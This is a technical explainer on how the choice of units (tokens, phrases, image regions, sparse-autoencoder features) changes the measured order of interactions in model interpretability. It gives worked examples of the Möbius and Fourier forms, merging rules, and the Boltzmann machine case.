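# Choosing the units for interaction discovery: how tokens, phrases, image regions and learned latent features change measured interaction order

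## What an interaction is and how its order is counted

Interaction discovery is a branch of machine-learning interpretability that looks for combinations of input parts whose joint effect on a model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a double negative, for example, two words that each make a film review sound worse can make it sound better side by side. The number of parts in a combination is its order, so the double negative has order two if the parts are words.

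Researchers often report that trained networks have few interactions, mostly of low order. How much we can learn about a network from this finding depends on what the researchers counted as one part.

### Units, masking and the value function

A unit is a part that the analyst keeps or removes as a whole. It can be a word, a token (the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one symbol), a sentence, a region of an image or a feature inside the network. The usual example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats each of its six words as a unit.

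To remove a unit, the analyst masks it by replacing it with a neutral value. For words, this is usually a placeholder token. In an experiment with a photograph, Kang and colleagues blurred the masked cells of a grid. The model then runs on the masked input, and the analyst records one number from its output. For the film review, this number is the logit of the positive class, the raw score for "positive" before the classifier turns scores into probabilities. A model that writes free text has no class score, so Kang and colleagues use the probability that the model still assigns to its original answer.

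The value function f assigns this number to every set S of kept units. A six-word input has 2⁶ = 64 subsets of words, so f is a table with 64 rows that describes only that input. This report always uses S for the kept units, but some papers use it for the masked units, which changes the coefficients.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, ran the sentence through a BERT language model already tuned to classify film reviews. The full sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect alone, and the pair had a large positive effect.

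### Subtracting the smaller effects

A smaller table with invented numbers shows how to separate these effects. Only "never" and "fails" are units, because the other four words stay in place throughout.

| Words kept | Text the model reads | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 1 |
| "never" | Her acting never ___ to impress | −1 |
| "fails" | Her acting ___ fails to impress | −3 |
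| both | Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |

The baseline score is 1. Adding only "never" lowers it to −1, an effect of −2, and adding only "fails" lowers it to −3, an effect of −4. If the two effects added up, the full sentence would score 1 − 2 − 4 = −5. It scores 3, so the interaction between the two words is 3 − (−5) = 8.

For a set S of any size, the interaction I(S) is what remains after subtracting the baseline and the effects of all smaller subsets. Written directly in terms of the scores:

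I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of units in S. For the pair this gives 3 − (−1) − (−3) + 1 = 8. With three units, one starts from the score of the triple and subtracts the scores of the three pairs. That removes each single unit's score once too often, so one adds the single scores back and finally subtracts the baseline. This alternation is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. Mathematicians call I(S) the Möbius coefficient. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, because it is the surplus that a coalition creates and no smaller coalition does.

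Summing the interactions inside a set also recovers the model's output on that set. In the table, keeping only "fails" gives 1 − 4 = −3, and keeping both words gives 1 − 2 − 4 + 8 = 3. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves this for every masked version of an input. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that no other numbers have this property. An interaction therefore behaves like a logical AND, contributing its full amount when all its members are present and nothing otherwise.

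Scores for single words lose this information. The Shapley value, a common attribution score, splits each interaction equally among its members, so "never" gets −2 + 4 = 2 and "fails" gets −4 + 4 = 0. "Fails" therefore looks irrelevant, although masking it in the full sentence lowers the model's score from 3 to −1.

### The same function in Fourier form

Many search methods describe the table with Fourier coefficients instead. For a set T, count how many of its members are among the kept units. The parity pattern of T is +1 when that count is even and −1 when it is odd. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average, over all 2ⁿ masks of n units, of the score times this pattern. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write it as

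F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S), summed over all sets S of kept units.

In the two-word table, the coefficient of the empty set is the mean score, (1 − 1 − 3 + 3)/4 = 0. The coefficient of "never" is (1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1, that of "fails" is (1 − 1 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0, and that of the pair is (1 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.

| Set | Interaction I | Fourier coefficient F |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1 | 0 |
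| "never" | −2 | −1 |
| "fails" | −4 | 0 |
| both | 8 | 2 |

Both columns describe the same four scores completely, but their values differ in every row. The interaction of "fails" is its effect while "never" is masked, which is −4. The Fourier coefficient also includes its effect while "never" is present, which is +4, so the two cancel to 0. Keeping "never" raises the score by 2 on average over the two states of "fails", but its coefficient is negative, at −1, because in this convention the pattern for a single unit equals −1 when that unit is kept.

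The columns are related exactly by the rule that I(T) equals (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over all sets that contain T. For "never" that is −2 × (−1 + 2) = −2. Under this rule, a function can have few coefficients in one form and very many in the other, so a claim that a model's interactions are sparse is incomplete unless it names the form. If the output depends only on whether the number of kept units is even or odd, one Fourier coefficient describes it, but all 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients are nonzero. An output that changes only when all n units are present has a single Möbius interaction and 2ⁿ small Fourier coefficients.

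The main practical reason to choose the Fourier form is that it is less sensitive to noise. Ren and colleagues point out that I(S) is a sum of 2^|S| scores, so random noise in the scores accumulates as the set grows. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the noise tends to cancel.

### Order, and how to measure what lies above it

The order of an interaction is the number of units in its set. For Fourier coefficients, this number is usually called the degree. Some vision studies instead use "order" to mean the number of other image regions visible while two regions interact. A value function is additive if a constant and first-order effects describe it fully. It is sparse if few of its interactions are far from zero, and low-degree if its large coefficients all belong to small sets.

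"Few", "large" and "small" have no fixed cut-offs. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient if it exceeds 5% of the strongest one, and a different cut-off would give a different count. Counting every nonzero interaction avoids this choice but is too sensitive to noise for real models. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of workshop notes, defines the degree of a function as the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. By that definition, a function of 100 units has degree 100 if noise gives the full set even a tiny nonzero coefficient.

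The residual above order r avoids both problems. It is the share of the output's variance, over random masks, that the best model with interactions up to order r leaves unexplained. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, define it for features inside language models, but the definition applies to any units. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on Boolean functions, shows that if each unit has an even chance of being kept, the variance equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all non-empty sets. The residual is then the fraction of that sum that comes from sets of more than r units. In the two-word table, the variance is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 and the pair accounts for 4 of it, so the residual is 0.8 above order one and zero above order two.

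The best additive model ignores "fails", predicts 1 when "never" is present and −1 when it is absent, and is off by 2 on every row. Deleting the pair's interaction of 8 gives a worse additive model, which predicts −5 for the full sentence and has a mean squared error of 16, over three times the variance. Ma and colleagues show that models up to order r are the same class in either form, so the best model's residual is the same whichever form the analyst uses.

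The residual above order one depends on how the masks are drawn. If each of the two words stays in with probability three quarters instead of one half, the residual falls from 0.8 to 0.375, even though the model and the units are the same. Lighter masking produces the full sentence more often, and an additive model can fit that input more closely by fitting the rarer ones less well. Residuals are comparable only if the analysts drew their masks in the same way.

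### Why search needs the low-degree assumption

Computing every interaction takes one model run for each subset of units, which is about a million runs for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. The number of sets of exactly d units grows far more slowly, roughly as nᵈ for small d. Among 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. An analyst who assumes that interactions have low order can drop nearly all the candidates, and if they are also assumed to be sparse, only a few of the rest need to be estimated. Butler and colleagues note that the problem is exponentially hard without any such assumption. Search algorithms such as SPEX and ProxySPEX rely on both assumptions.

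Decent evidence supports the assumptions on small inputs. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues computed all the coefficients for three models with about 20 units each: a tumour classifier, a sentiment classifier and a question-answering model. A few thousand coefficients out of about a million reproduced the outputs almost exactly. Ren and colleagues chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and tested three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that in more recent language models, the top 3% to 5% of interactions approximately reproduce the output on every masked input.

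How low the order is varies a good deal. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues fitted models of increasing order to inputs of 8 to 15 units. Subtracting their average fit from one gives an estimate of the residual:

| Task and units | Above order 1 | Above order 2 | Above order 3 | Above order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Questions over several articles, sentences | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

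Pairs of words explain nearly all of the variance for the reviews, but even sets of four sentences leave 16% unexplained for the questions. The two rows also differ in model and task, so the units alone do not account for the gap. Still, the gap shows that bigger units do not always mean lower order.

Some of the evidence that interactions are low-order is weaker than it looks. A method that lists interactions only up to order three will report none of order four, even if the model has them. Ren and colleagues' proof that interactions are sparse also assumes a limit on order, since one of its three conditions is that all interactions above some order are zero. The proof therefore cannot count as evidence for low order. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) states the same condition on order.

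### A fact about the model or about the units?

Every number so far comes from a table of scores whose columns the analyst chose before running the model. Suppose a phrase of four tokens affects the output only when all four are present. This is one fourth-order interaction if the analyst masks the tokens separately, but a first-order effect in the same model if the analyst masks the phrase as a whole.

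Published studies routinely make such choices. Ren and colleagues show interactions in point clouds of motorbikes (3D shapes stored as sets of points), such as one between the light and the front wheel. Each point cloud has 2,500 points, and the units are labelled parts that came with the dataset. For image classifiers, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) divides an internal feature map into 25 blocks, uses the ten most active as units and leaves the others unmasked. Findings of sparsity from these set-ups apply to a model together with a particular way of dividing its input.

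Ren and colleagues discuss a network that recognises sky if any one of several blue patches is visible. With ten patches, this rule produces 1,023 interactions of equal strength, one for every non-empty set of patches. They suggest treating the rule as a single concept. If the patches are merged into one unit, the rule becomes a first-order effect, so low order may reflect the choice of units as well as the model.

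The choice of units matters most where they are not given in advance. In images, a common choice is the superpixel, a connected region of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm. Superpixels reduce an image from many thousands of pixels to perhaps a few dozen units, and their borders tend to follow visible edges.

Units inside a network usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent feature, which the analyst can mask by subtracting its contribution from the activation.

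*PolySAE* (2026) points out that standard sparse autoencoders assume features combine additively. The features do add up to reconstruct the activation, but later layers can still make them interact. Ma and colleagues measured how much this interaction depends on the choice of features. They kept the model and the selected part of the activation fixed, and replaced the learned features with random rotations of them, which are mixtures that add up to the same total. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the learned features had a lower median residual above order one than the mixtures.

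## Predicting what happens to order when units are merged or split

An analyst who knows every interaction among single tokens can calculate the interactions among phrases without running the model again, as long as masking a phrase gives the model the same input as masking all of its tokens. Replacing a four-token phrase with one placeholder instead of four breaks this condition.

### The merging rule

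In the two-word table for "Her acting never fails to impress", the interactions were −2 for "never", −4 for "fails" and 8 for the pair. If the analyst merges the two words into one unit, "never fails", only two of the four rows remain, with a score of 1 when the phrase is masked and 3 when it is kept. The new unit has a first-order effect of 2, which is the sum of the three old interactions (−2 − 4 + 8).

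The same thing happens with any number of units. Divide the units into groups so that each unit belongs to exactly one group, and let g(T) be the model's score when the analyst keeps every unit in the groups T and masks the rest. A score is always the sum of the interactions inside the kept set. Say that a set of units R touches a group if at least one member of R is in it. The interaction I(R) then counts towards g(T) exactly when T includes every group that R touches. Collecting the old interactions by the groups they touch gives the merging rule:

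I′(T) = Σ I(R), summed over all sets R that touch every group in T and no other group.

By construction, g(T) is the sum of I′ over all subsets of T. Only one set of numbers has this property, so the I′ are the interactions among the groups. For example, if tokens a, b and c are grouped as {a, b} and {c}, the interaction between the two groups is I(ac) + I(bc) + I(abc).

The rule is a special case of a formula that Kang and colleagues prove in *Learning to Understand* for a different purpose. Their search algorithm saves model runs by using only selected masks, so it measures sums of interactions instead of individual ones, an effect that engineers call aliasing. A matrix H of zeros and ones determines which interactions share a sum. If each row of H lists the members of one group, two interactions share a sum exactly when they touch the same groups. The result also appears in game theory.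 *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) includes a lemma on the Harsanyi dividends of a game after one coalition becomes a single player.

Merging units cannot raise the highest interaction order. A set of k units belongs to at most k merged groups, so each interaction keeps its order or moves to a lower one. Splitting units also cannot lower the highest order, because merging the pieces again would then raise it. Merging cannot increase the number of nonzero interactions, since each old interaction contributes to exactly one new interaction.

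These guarantees are less useful than they seem, because noise alone can raise the highest order to the number of units. Analysts usually want to know what share of the variance lies above a given order. Merging can increase that share, and the Fourier form shows when this happens.

### The same rule for Fourier coefficients

The parity pattern of a set R depends on whether the number of kept members of R is even or odd. When the analyst masks whole groups, the members of R in one group come and go together. A group that holds two of them adds either zero or two to the count, which never changes the parity. A group that holds an odd number flips the parity whenever it is kept. The parity over R therefore becomes a parity over the groups that hold an odd number of its members:

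F′(T) is the sum of F(R) over all sets R with an odd number of members in each group of T and an even number, possibly zero, in every other group.

Before merging, the coefficients for "never fails" were 0 for the empty set, −1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for the pair. The pair has two members in the merged unit, so its coefficient moves to the empty set, whose new coefficient is 0 + 2 = 2. The merged unit's coefficient is −1 + 0 = −1. These values match the two remaining scores, 1 and 3, since their mean is 2 and half of 1 − 3 is −1.

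In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues give the general version as

u(ℓ) = f(Mᵀℓ) ⟺ U(j) = Σ F(k), summed over all k with Mk = j.

Here ℓ is a list of on/off switches, M is a matrix of zeros and ones with one row per switch and one column per unit, and u is the score as a function of the switches. U holds the Fourier coefficients of u, k marks a set of units, and j marks a set of switches. All arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The merging rule is the case where each switch controls one group of units, and its row has a 1 for each unit in that group. Each unit belongs to one group, so each column contains a single 1. Mᵀℓ then has a 1 for each unit whose group is switched on, and Mk has a 1 for each group that contains an odd number of members of k.

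Kang and colleagues fill M at random to spread the large coefficients across different sums, where the algorithm can identify them one at a time. An analyst who merges tokens into phrases chooses the groups for their meaning, and several large coefficients may well fall into the same sum.

This affects the residual above order one. The coefficient of a single unit stays first-order, since its group holds one member of the set. Coefficients of larger sets can keep their order, drop to a lower one or become part of the constant. Merging can raise the residual only if two or more nonzero coefficients are added into the same sum, other than the constant, and cancel or reinforce each other.

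### Three worked examples

In the examples below, a letter equals 1 if its unit is kept and 0 if it is masked, so the product ab is 1 only when both units are kept. Capital letters stand for merged units. Each unit, merged or not, is kept with probability 1/2.

| Function | Units | Function after merging | Total variance | Variance above order 1 | Residual above order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
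| abcd | four tokens | | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.73 |
| | {a, b}, {c, d} | AB | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| | {a, b, c, d} | A | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| ab + cd | four tokens | | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| | {a, b}, {c, d} | A + B | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| | {a, c}, {b, d} | 2AB | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.33 |
| a − b + 0.5ac | three tokens | | 0.672 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| | {a, b}, {c} | 0.5Ac | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.33 |

The first function is a logical AND of four tokens. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, give the example "raining cats and dogs", which means heavy rain only when all four words are present. The output is 1 on only one of the 16 masks, and every Fourier coefficient has the same size, 1/16. The 15 non-empty sets therefore have equal shares of the variance. Four of them are single tokens, so the first-order share is 4/15, or 27%.

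Merging the tokens into "raining cats" and "and dogs" leaves an AND of two units. Two of the three non-empty subsets of these units contain a single unit, so the first-order share is 2/3. If the whole idiom is one unit, the share is 1. In general, an AND of d units has a first-order share of d/(2ᵈ − 1). If the tokenizer splits "raining" into "rain" and "-ing", the share drops from 4/15 (27%) to 5/31 (16%). With ten pieces, it is about 1%.

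The borders between the phrases make no difference here. Grouping the words into "raining cats and" and "dogs" also gives an AND of two units with a first-order share of 2/3. So a fall in the residual is weak evidence that the analyst found the right phrases.

Borders do matter for the second function, ab + cd, whose residual is 1/3 with single tokens. The groups {a, b} and {c, d} match the two products, so the function becomes A + B, which is additive. The groups {a, c} and {b, d} split each product between them, so the function becomes 2AB. Its highest order is still two and its residual is still 1/3, although the variance above order one has doubled. Pairing a with d gives the same result, so only one of the three ways to group the tokens into pairs helps. Random groupings of the same sizes are therefore a useful control.

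In the third function, a − b + 0.5ac, merging makes the residual much larger. Take a review that calls a film "truly brilliant but dull". Suppose "brilliant" (a) adds 1 to the score, "dull" (b) subtracts 1, and "truly" (c) adds 0.5 if "brilliant" is also present. The Fourier coefficients are −5/8 for a, 1/2 for b, −1/8 for c and 1/8 for the pair of a and c. Their squares are 25/64, 16/64, 1/64 and 1/64. The pair accounts for 1/43 of the sum of the squares, about 2.3%, so most analysts would call this function additive.

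Merging "brilliant" and "dull" into one unit cancels their first-order effects and leaves only 0.5Ac. As with any AND of two units, a third of this term's variance is above first order. The interaction's variance is 1/64 both before and after the merge, but its share of the total rises because the much larger first-order effects are gone. An analyst should therefore expect this problem in groups whose members push the output in opposite directions, such as praise and criticism in one sentence of a film review.

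Merging preserves exact additivity but not near-additivity. If a function has no interactions above order r, no grouping can create any, but if it has small ones, a grouping can make them dominant. This includes interactions too weak to be counted as salient under a cut-off such as 5% of the strongest one. If the third example had 0.04ac instead of 0.5ac, the interaction would fall below this cut-off before merging and be the strongest one afterwards.

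All these changes in the residual come from the masks. Suppose the analyst keeps tokens as units but uses only masks that keep or drop whole phrases. On those masks, a fitted model with interactions up to order r among tokens can produce the same outputs as one with interactions up to order r among phrases, so the best fit is equally good in both cases. Grouping four tokens into two phrases leaves 4 of the 16 masks. In the idiom example, the complete idiom appears in one mask in 16 when the analyst masks tokens, one in four with two phrases and one in two with a single phrase. A lower residual for phrases thus means that the analyzed model behaves more additively on inputs with whole phrases, but it can still be as far from additive as before on inputs with broken phrases.

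### What merging discards

Merging units hides all structure inside the group. Once "never fails" is a single unit with an effect of +2, it looks like any mildly positive word, and nothing in the results shows that "fails" alone lowers the score by 4. A table for m phrases has 2ᵐ scores, fewer than the 2ⁿ for n tokens, so an analyst who started with phrases has to run the model again to learn about the tokens.

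Merging units also removes interactions that cancel each other, which is sometimes what the analyst wants. In the sky rule with ten blue patches, 512 interactions equal +1 and 511 equal −1, so merging the patches leaves a single effect of 1. The rule is a simple OR, and the many interactions came from describing it in terms of ANDs. In "truly brilliant but dull", by contrast, merging removes the two strongest effects in the sentence.

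Zheng and colleagues offer a way to estimate the loss before merging. They start from the fact that a group's Shapley value often differs from the sum of its members' Shapley values. They score a group using only the interactions that contain all of its members, and prove that the difference between this score and the sum of the members' Shapley values comes entirely from interactions that contain some members but not all. For "never fails", the group's score is 8 and the single-word effects contribute −6, so the two Shapley values add up to 2. The merged unit's effect is also 2, because merging adds the single-word effects to the group's score.

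Zheng and colleagues use this to build a measure, Q, of how far the model treats a group as a whole. Q is the share of the absolute strength of the group's interactions that comes from interactions containing every member, so merging the group hides little when Q is near 1. For "never fails", Q is 8/(8 + 2 + 4) = 0.57 if we count only AND interactions. They also count OR interactions, which contribute when at least one member is present.

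They checked the measure on small networks trained to reproduce functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.95 for groups that the true interactions always contained whole, and 0.01 for groups they only ever contained in part. They then tested it on a BERT model with film-review sentences. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74, and "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.43. The ranking is sensible, but two hand-picked phrases are weak evidence of how well Q works across a whole text. Q also requires the token-level interactions, so it cannot help an analyst who wants to merge tokens because there are too many to search.

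Applying the merging rule to fitted interactions adds a further risk, because a fit that is excellent when single tokens are masked may be poor when whole phrases are masked. For a long text, an analyst will have only estimates of the largest interactions. SPEX and similar methods check these estimates on random masks of single units, and Kang and colleagues use 10,000 such masks per input. If a text has 100 tokens in 20 phrases, the chance that a random token mask keeps or drops every phrase as a whole is 2²⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, so the check would not reveal a poor fit on phrase masks. Running the model a few hundred more times with whole phrases masked would reveal it.

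### When the division inside a group is arbitrary

Merging has an advantage when the analyst has no good reason to prefer one way of dividing a group over another. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) make this argument for credit scoring in *Why Groups Matter*. Their toy model predicts defaults from three numbers: payments less than three months late, payments more than three months late, and income. A bank could instead record the total number of late payments and the number that are more than three months late. The information is the same, so they argue that late payments should receive the same share of the prediction either way.

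Adding up Shapley values fails this test. In the example, all of the client's late payments are more than three months late, so the first number is zero and has no effect. Either of the other two numbers alone raises the prediction from about 0 to about 1, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, and late payments get one half. With the second way of recording, three numbers are each sufficient alone and two of them describe late payments, so late payments get two thirds.

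If the analyst merges the two late-payment numbers into one unit, the result is one half under both recordings. Merging also removes the difference in interaction order. "Any one of two is enough" has highest order two and "any one of three is enough" has highest order three, so the change in bookkeeping raised the order by one, but after merging, the order is two under both recordings. The merging rule cannot predict the effect of the bookkeeping change itself, because adding two numbers to make a new one changes the coordinates rather than grouping them. Latent features raise the same difficulty.

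Summed Shapley values can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their toy models, raising the number of late payments from 2 to 4 lowers the summed attribution of the late-payment group from 1.33 to 1.16, while the merged unit's attribution stays at about 1.00. Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal in a public credit dataset, where making one late payment even later reduced the group's summed attribution.

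This is a good argument for merging numbers that describe one thing in the same unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues do not extend it to late payments and income, which no one would propose combining into one record. The argument also does not carry over easily to text. It applies to the tokens within a word, since a word might be divided in several ways, but the words of a sentence are not interchangeable descriptions of one quantity.

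### Additive scores for single features and for groups

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for groups. It studies networks that sum contributions, each calculated from one group of input features, and argues that these networks cannot model even simple polynomials well if every group contains a single feature.

You et al. measure this with two kinds of error. For insertion, they restore a set of features to a fully masked input. The error is the difference between the actual change in output and the summed contributions of all groups that are now complete. For deletion, they remove a set of features from the full input. The error is the difference between the actual drop in output and the summed contributions of all groups that lost at least one member. They add up the absolute errors over all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features.

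Their test functions are a monomial, which is the product of all d features, and a binomial, which is the sum of two overlapping products. For the binomial, they divide the features into three equal blocks. One product covers the first and second blocks, and the other covers the second and third.

| Function and contributions | What You and colleagues prove | What they conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Monomial, single features, insertion | Total error of at most 1 is achievable | |
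| Monomial, single features, deletion | A lower bound, which a solver can compute for each d | The bound grows exponentially with d |
| Binomial, single features, insertion | A lower bound, which a solver can compute for each d | The bound grows exponentially with d |
| Polynomial with m terms, groups, both errors | Zero error is achievable with at most m groups | |

The conjectures are based on curves that You and colleagues fitted to values computed for 2 to 20 features. The lower-bound theorems give no rate of growth.

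The monomial, which is the AND of all the features, shows how much the choice of error matters. For insertion, assigning every feature a contribution of zero is correct on every set except the full one, where it is off by 1. For deletion, the output drops from 1 to 0 as soon as any feature is missing, and no sum of single-feature contributions can match that. The two errors differ because insertion requires the additive model to be exact on the empty input, while deletion requires it to be exact on the full one. The residual above order one uses the best additive model with a free constant, which doesn't have to be exact on either input.

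Even if the conjectures are true, the total error over all sets can grow exponentially while the typical error shrinks, because the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. For the binomial with 18 features, giving every feature a contribution of zero leaves a total insertion error of 128, summed over 262,144 sets. For the monomial, giving each feature a contribution of 2/d leaves an average deletion error of about 0.25 with 10 features and 0.18 with 20.

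For an AND of many units, nearly all of the variance lies above first order, but the variance is close to zero because random masks almost never leave every unit in place. An additive model therefore has a tiny residual error on average, even though it explains almost none of the variance. Anyone who claims that additive models fail on such functions needs to say which of these measures they are using.

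The result for groups also does not carry over to merging, because merged units cannot overlap and the two groups that give zero error for the binomial both contain the second block of features. If the three blocks are merged into units A, B and C, the binomial becomes AB + BC, which has a quarter of its variance above first order. Without overlap, the binomial is additive only if a single unit contains all the features.

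When groups can overlap, zero insertion error restates the known fact that a score equals the sum of the interactions inside the kept set. The groups that You and colleagues use are the sets of features that interact, so a function with a thousand interactions may need a thousand groups. Each of the two groups in the 18-feature binomial contains 12 features, and each is still an interaction of order 12 when the analyst masks the features one at a time.

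## Predicting what happens to order when units are replaced by latent features

Merging and splitting only regroup parts of the input, whereas the network computes latent features from the input. A feature can depend on many tokens, and those tokens can also contribute to other features. The model can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into latent features and g, the rest of the network, turns those features into the output. Masking features produces a table of scores for g, which omits interactions among tokens that happen inside h.

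### Where the order goes

The parity of n bits is +1 if an even number of them are on and −1 otherwise. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficient has degree n. If h computes the parity and outputs it as a single feature, g only has to copy that feature, so a function of order n in the bits is first-order in the feature.

A much simpler h also works. It counts the bits that are on, c = x₁ + … + xₙ, which is additive, and g(c) = cos(πc) then gives the right answer. Although g reverses direction at every step, c is its only argument, so there is no other unit for c to interact with. The table for g has two rows, one with c kept and one with c masked, and a constant plus a first-order effect fits any two numbers.

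High order among the inputs can therefore end up in the encoder h or in a curved response to a single feature, and the order among features doesn't measure either. If every feature is binary, only the first is possible, because any function of one binary feature is a straight line. Suppose g has order at most r in the features and each feature has order at most q in the bits. Each term of g multiplies at most r features, and each feature is a sum of products of at most q bits, so f has order at most r × q. To describe the parity of 12 bits with pairs of features, an analyst therefore needs at least one feature of order six or more, while a first-order description needs at least one of order 12.

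If a latent feature is a weighted sum of inputs and the output depends only on that feature, treating the feature as one unit can hide interactions among the inputs. The steepness of the curve relating the feature to the output limits the average order of those interactions. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (2019) studies such functions using mean dimension, the average interaction order weighted by share of variance. If the curve has slope at most C and the output has variance σ², the mean dimension is at most C²/σ², however many inputs there are. If the curve jumps, the mean dimension can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs.

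### Removing an interaction with a rotation

Suppose the output is the product xy of two activations, and masking sets an activation to zero. Define s = (x + y)/√2 and d = (x − y)/√2, which are the same two numbers after a rotation by 45 degrees. Then

xy = (s² − d²)/2,

and the product has become a sum of two separate effects. With x = 3 and y = 1, the scores are:

| Kept | State (x, y) | Output |
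|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x only | (3, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| s only | (2, 2) | 4 |
| d only | (1, −1) | −1 |
| both, in either system | (3, 1) | 3 |

The interaction between x and y is 3, but s and d have no interaction because their separate effects, 4 and −1, add up to the full output of 3. The network and its empty and full states are the same in both cases. Only the intermediate states differ, since masking y tests the network at (3, 0), while masking d tests it at (2, 2).

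The rotation can also create an interaction, so neither coordinate system is simpler in general. For example, the output (x² − y²)/2 is additive in x and y, but it equals sd, a pure interaction between s and d.

### The quadratic rule

Both outputs are cases of ½hᵀHh, where h is the vector of activations and H is a symmetric matrix that describes the curvature of the output. Ma and colleagues write the activation as h⁰ + Σδᵢ, summed over the kept features. Here δᵢ is the contribution of feature i, its strength times its fixed direction, and h⁰ is everything the analyst leaves in place. In the alternating sum for the interaction of features i and j, everything cancels except one term:

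I(ij) = δᵢᵀHδⱼ.

The interaction does not depend on the background h⁰, so it is the same whichever other features are present, and there are no interactions above order two. If each feature is kept with probability 1/2, the residual above order one is the sum of (δᵢᵀHδⱼ)² over all pairs, divided by 16 times the variance.

In the product example, H swaps the two coordinates of a vector. The contributions of x and y are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so their interaction is 3. The contributions of s and d are (2, 2) and (1, −1), so their interaction is −2 + 2 = 0. The two contributions in each pair are at right angles, so right angles between features do not prevent interactions. The interaction is zero only when δᵢ is at right angles to Hδⱼ. Eigenvectors of H that are at right angles to each other always meet this condition, because H only stretches or flips them. In this example, the directions of s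 and d are the eigenvectors.

Some real network layers are exactly quadratic. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies bilinear layers, which apply two linear maps to the same input and multiply the results entry by entry. It uses only the weights to split these layers into eigenvectors with sparse interactions. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) finds that a small number of directions account for most of the computation in layers trained on various tasks, and that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than the gated layers used in competitive language models. The rule is exact for one such layer, but not for a network with more layers on top.

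For other smooth networks, the rule is approximate and becomes more accurate as the contributions shrink. Halving every contribution roughly halves the first-order effects but divides the interactions by four, so the residual should fall. Ma and colleagues observed this in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

If the rest of the network is affine, meaning g(h) = c + wᵀh, it has no curvature, so each feature adds wᵀδᵢ whatever else is present. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual above order one is zero in this case, which they use as a control. The proof holds for learned features, single neurons and random directions. Finding that features are additive just before a linear readout therefore provides no evidence about whether they are good features.

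### Boltzmann machines

Statistical physics has a classical example of order that depends on which variables are in the description. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a two-layer network that assigns probabilities to patterns of visible binary units vᵢ with the help of hidden units zμ. di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, give its energy, which is lower for more probable patterns:

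E(v, z) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ vᵢwᵢμzμ + Σ Uμ(zμ).

Every term involves either one unit or one visible and one hidden unit. Summing the probabilities over all states of the hidden units gives

log p(v) = Σ bᵢvᵢ + Σ Kμ(Σ wᵢμvᵢ) + constant,

where the curve Kμ depends on the type of hidden unit. Each hidden unit has turned into a latent feature: a weighted sum of visible units, passed through a curve. The log-probability is additive in these sums, but the curves make the visible units interact. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (2021) gives explicit formulas for the interactions. They are the same alternating sums as I(S), with the log-probability as the score.

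In a small example, one hidden unit with states 0 and 1 is connected to three visible units by weights of 2, and all biases are zero. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a visible configuration is ln(1 + e^(2k)), where k is the number of visible units that are on. For k = 0 to 3, this gives 0.693, 2.127, 4.018 and 6.002. The interaction is 4.018 − 2 × 2.127 + 0.693 = 0.457 for each pair and −0.364 for the triple. The three-way interaction is about 80% as strong as the pairwise ones, even though no term in the energy joins more than two units.

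The type of hidden unit determines the highest interaction order. If the hidden units are Gaussian, K is quadratic and there are no interactions above pairwise order. The interaction between visible units i and j is then Σ wᵢμwⱼμ, which is the quadratic rule with H equal to the identity matrix. Other types produce interactions of every order. Di Sarra and Roudi calculated the typical sizes of these interactions for random Gaussian weights and found that low orders usually dominate, except when hidden units have an exponential response. In that case, the average interaction of order k is proportional to γᵏ, where γ is the average of eʷ − 1, so interactions grow with order if γ is above 1.

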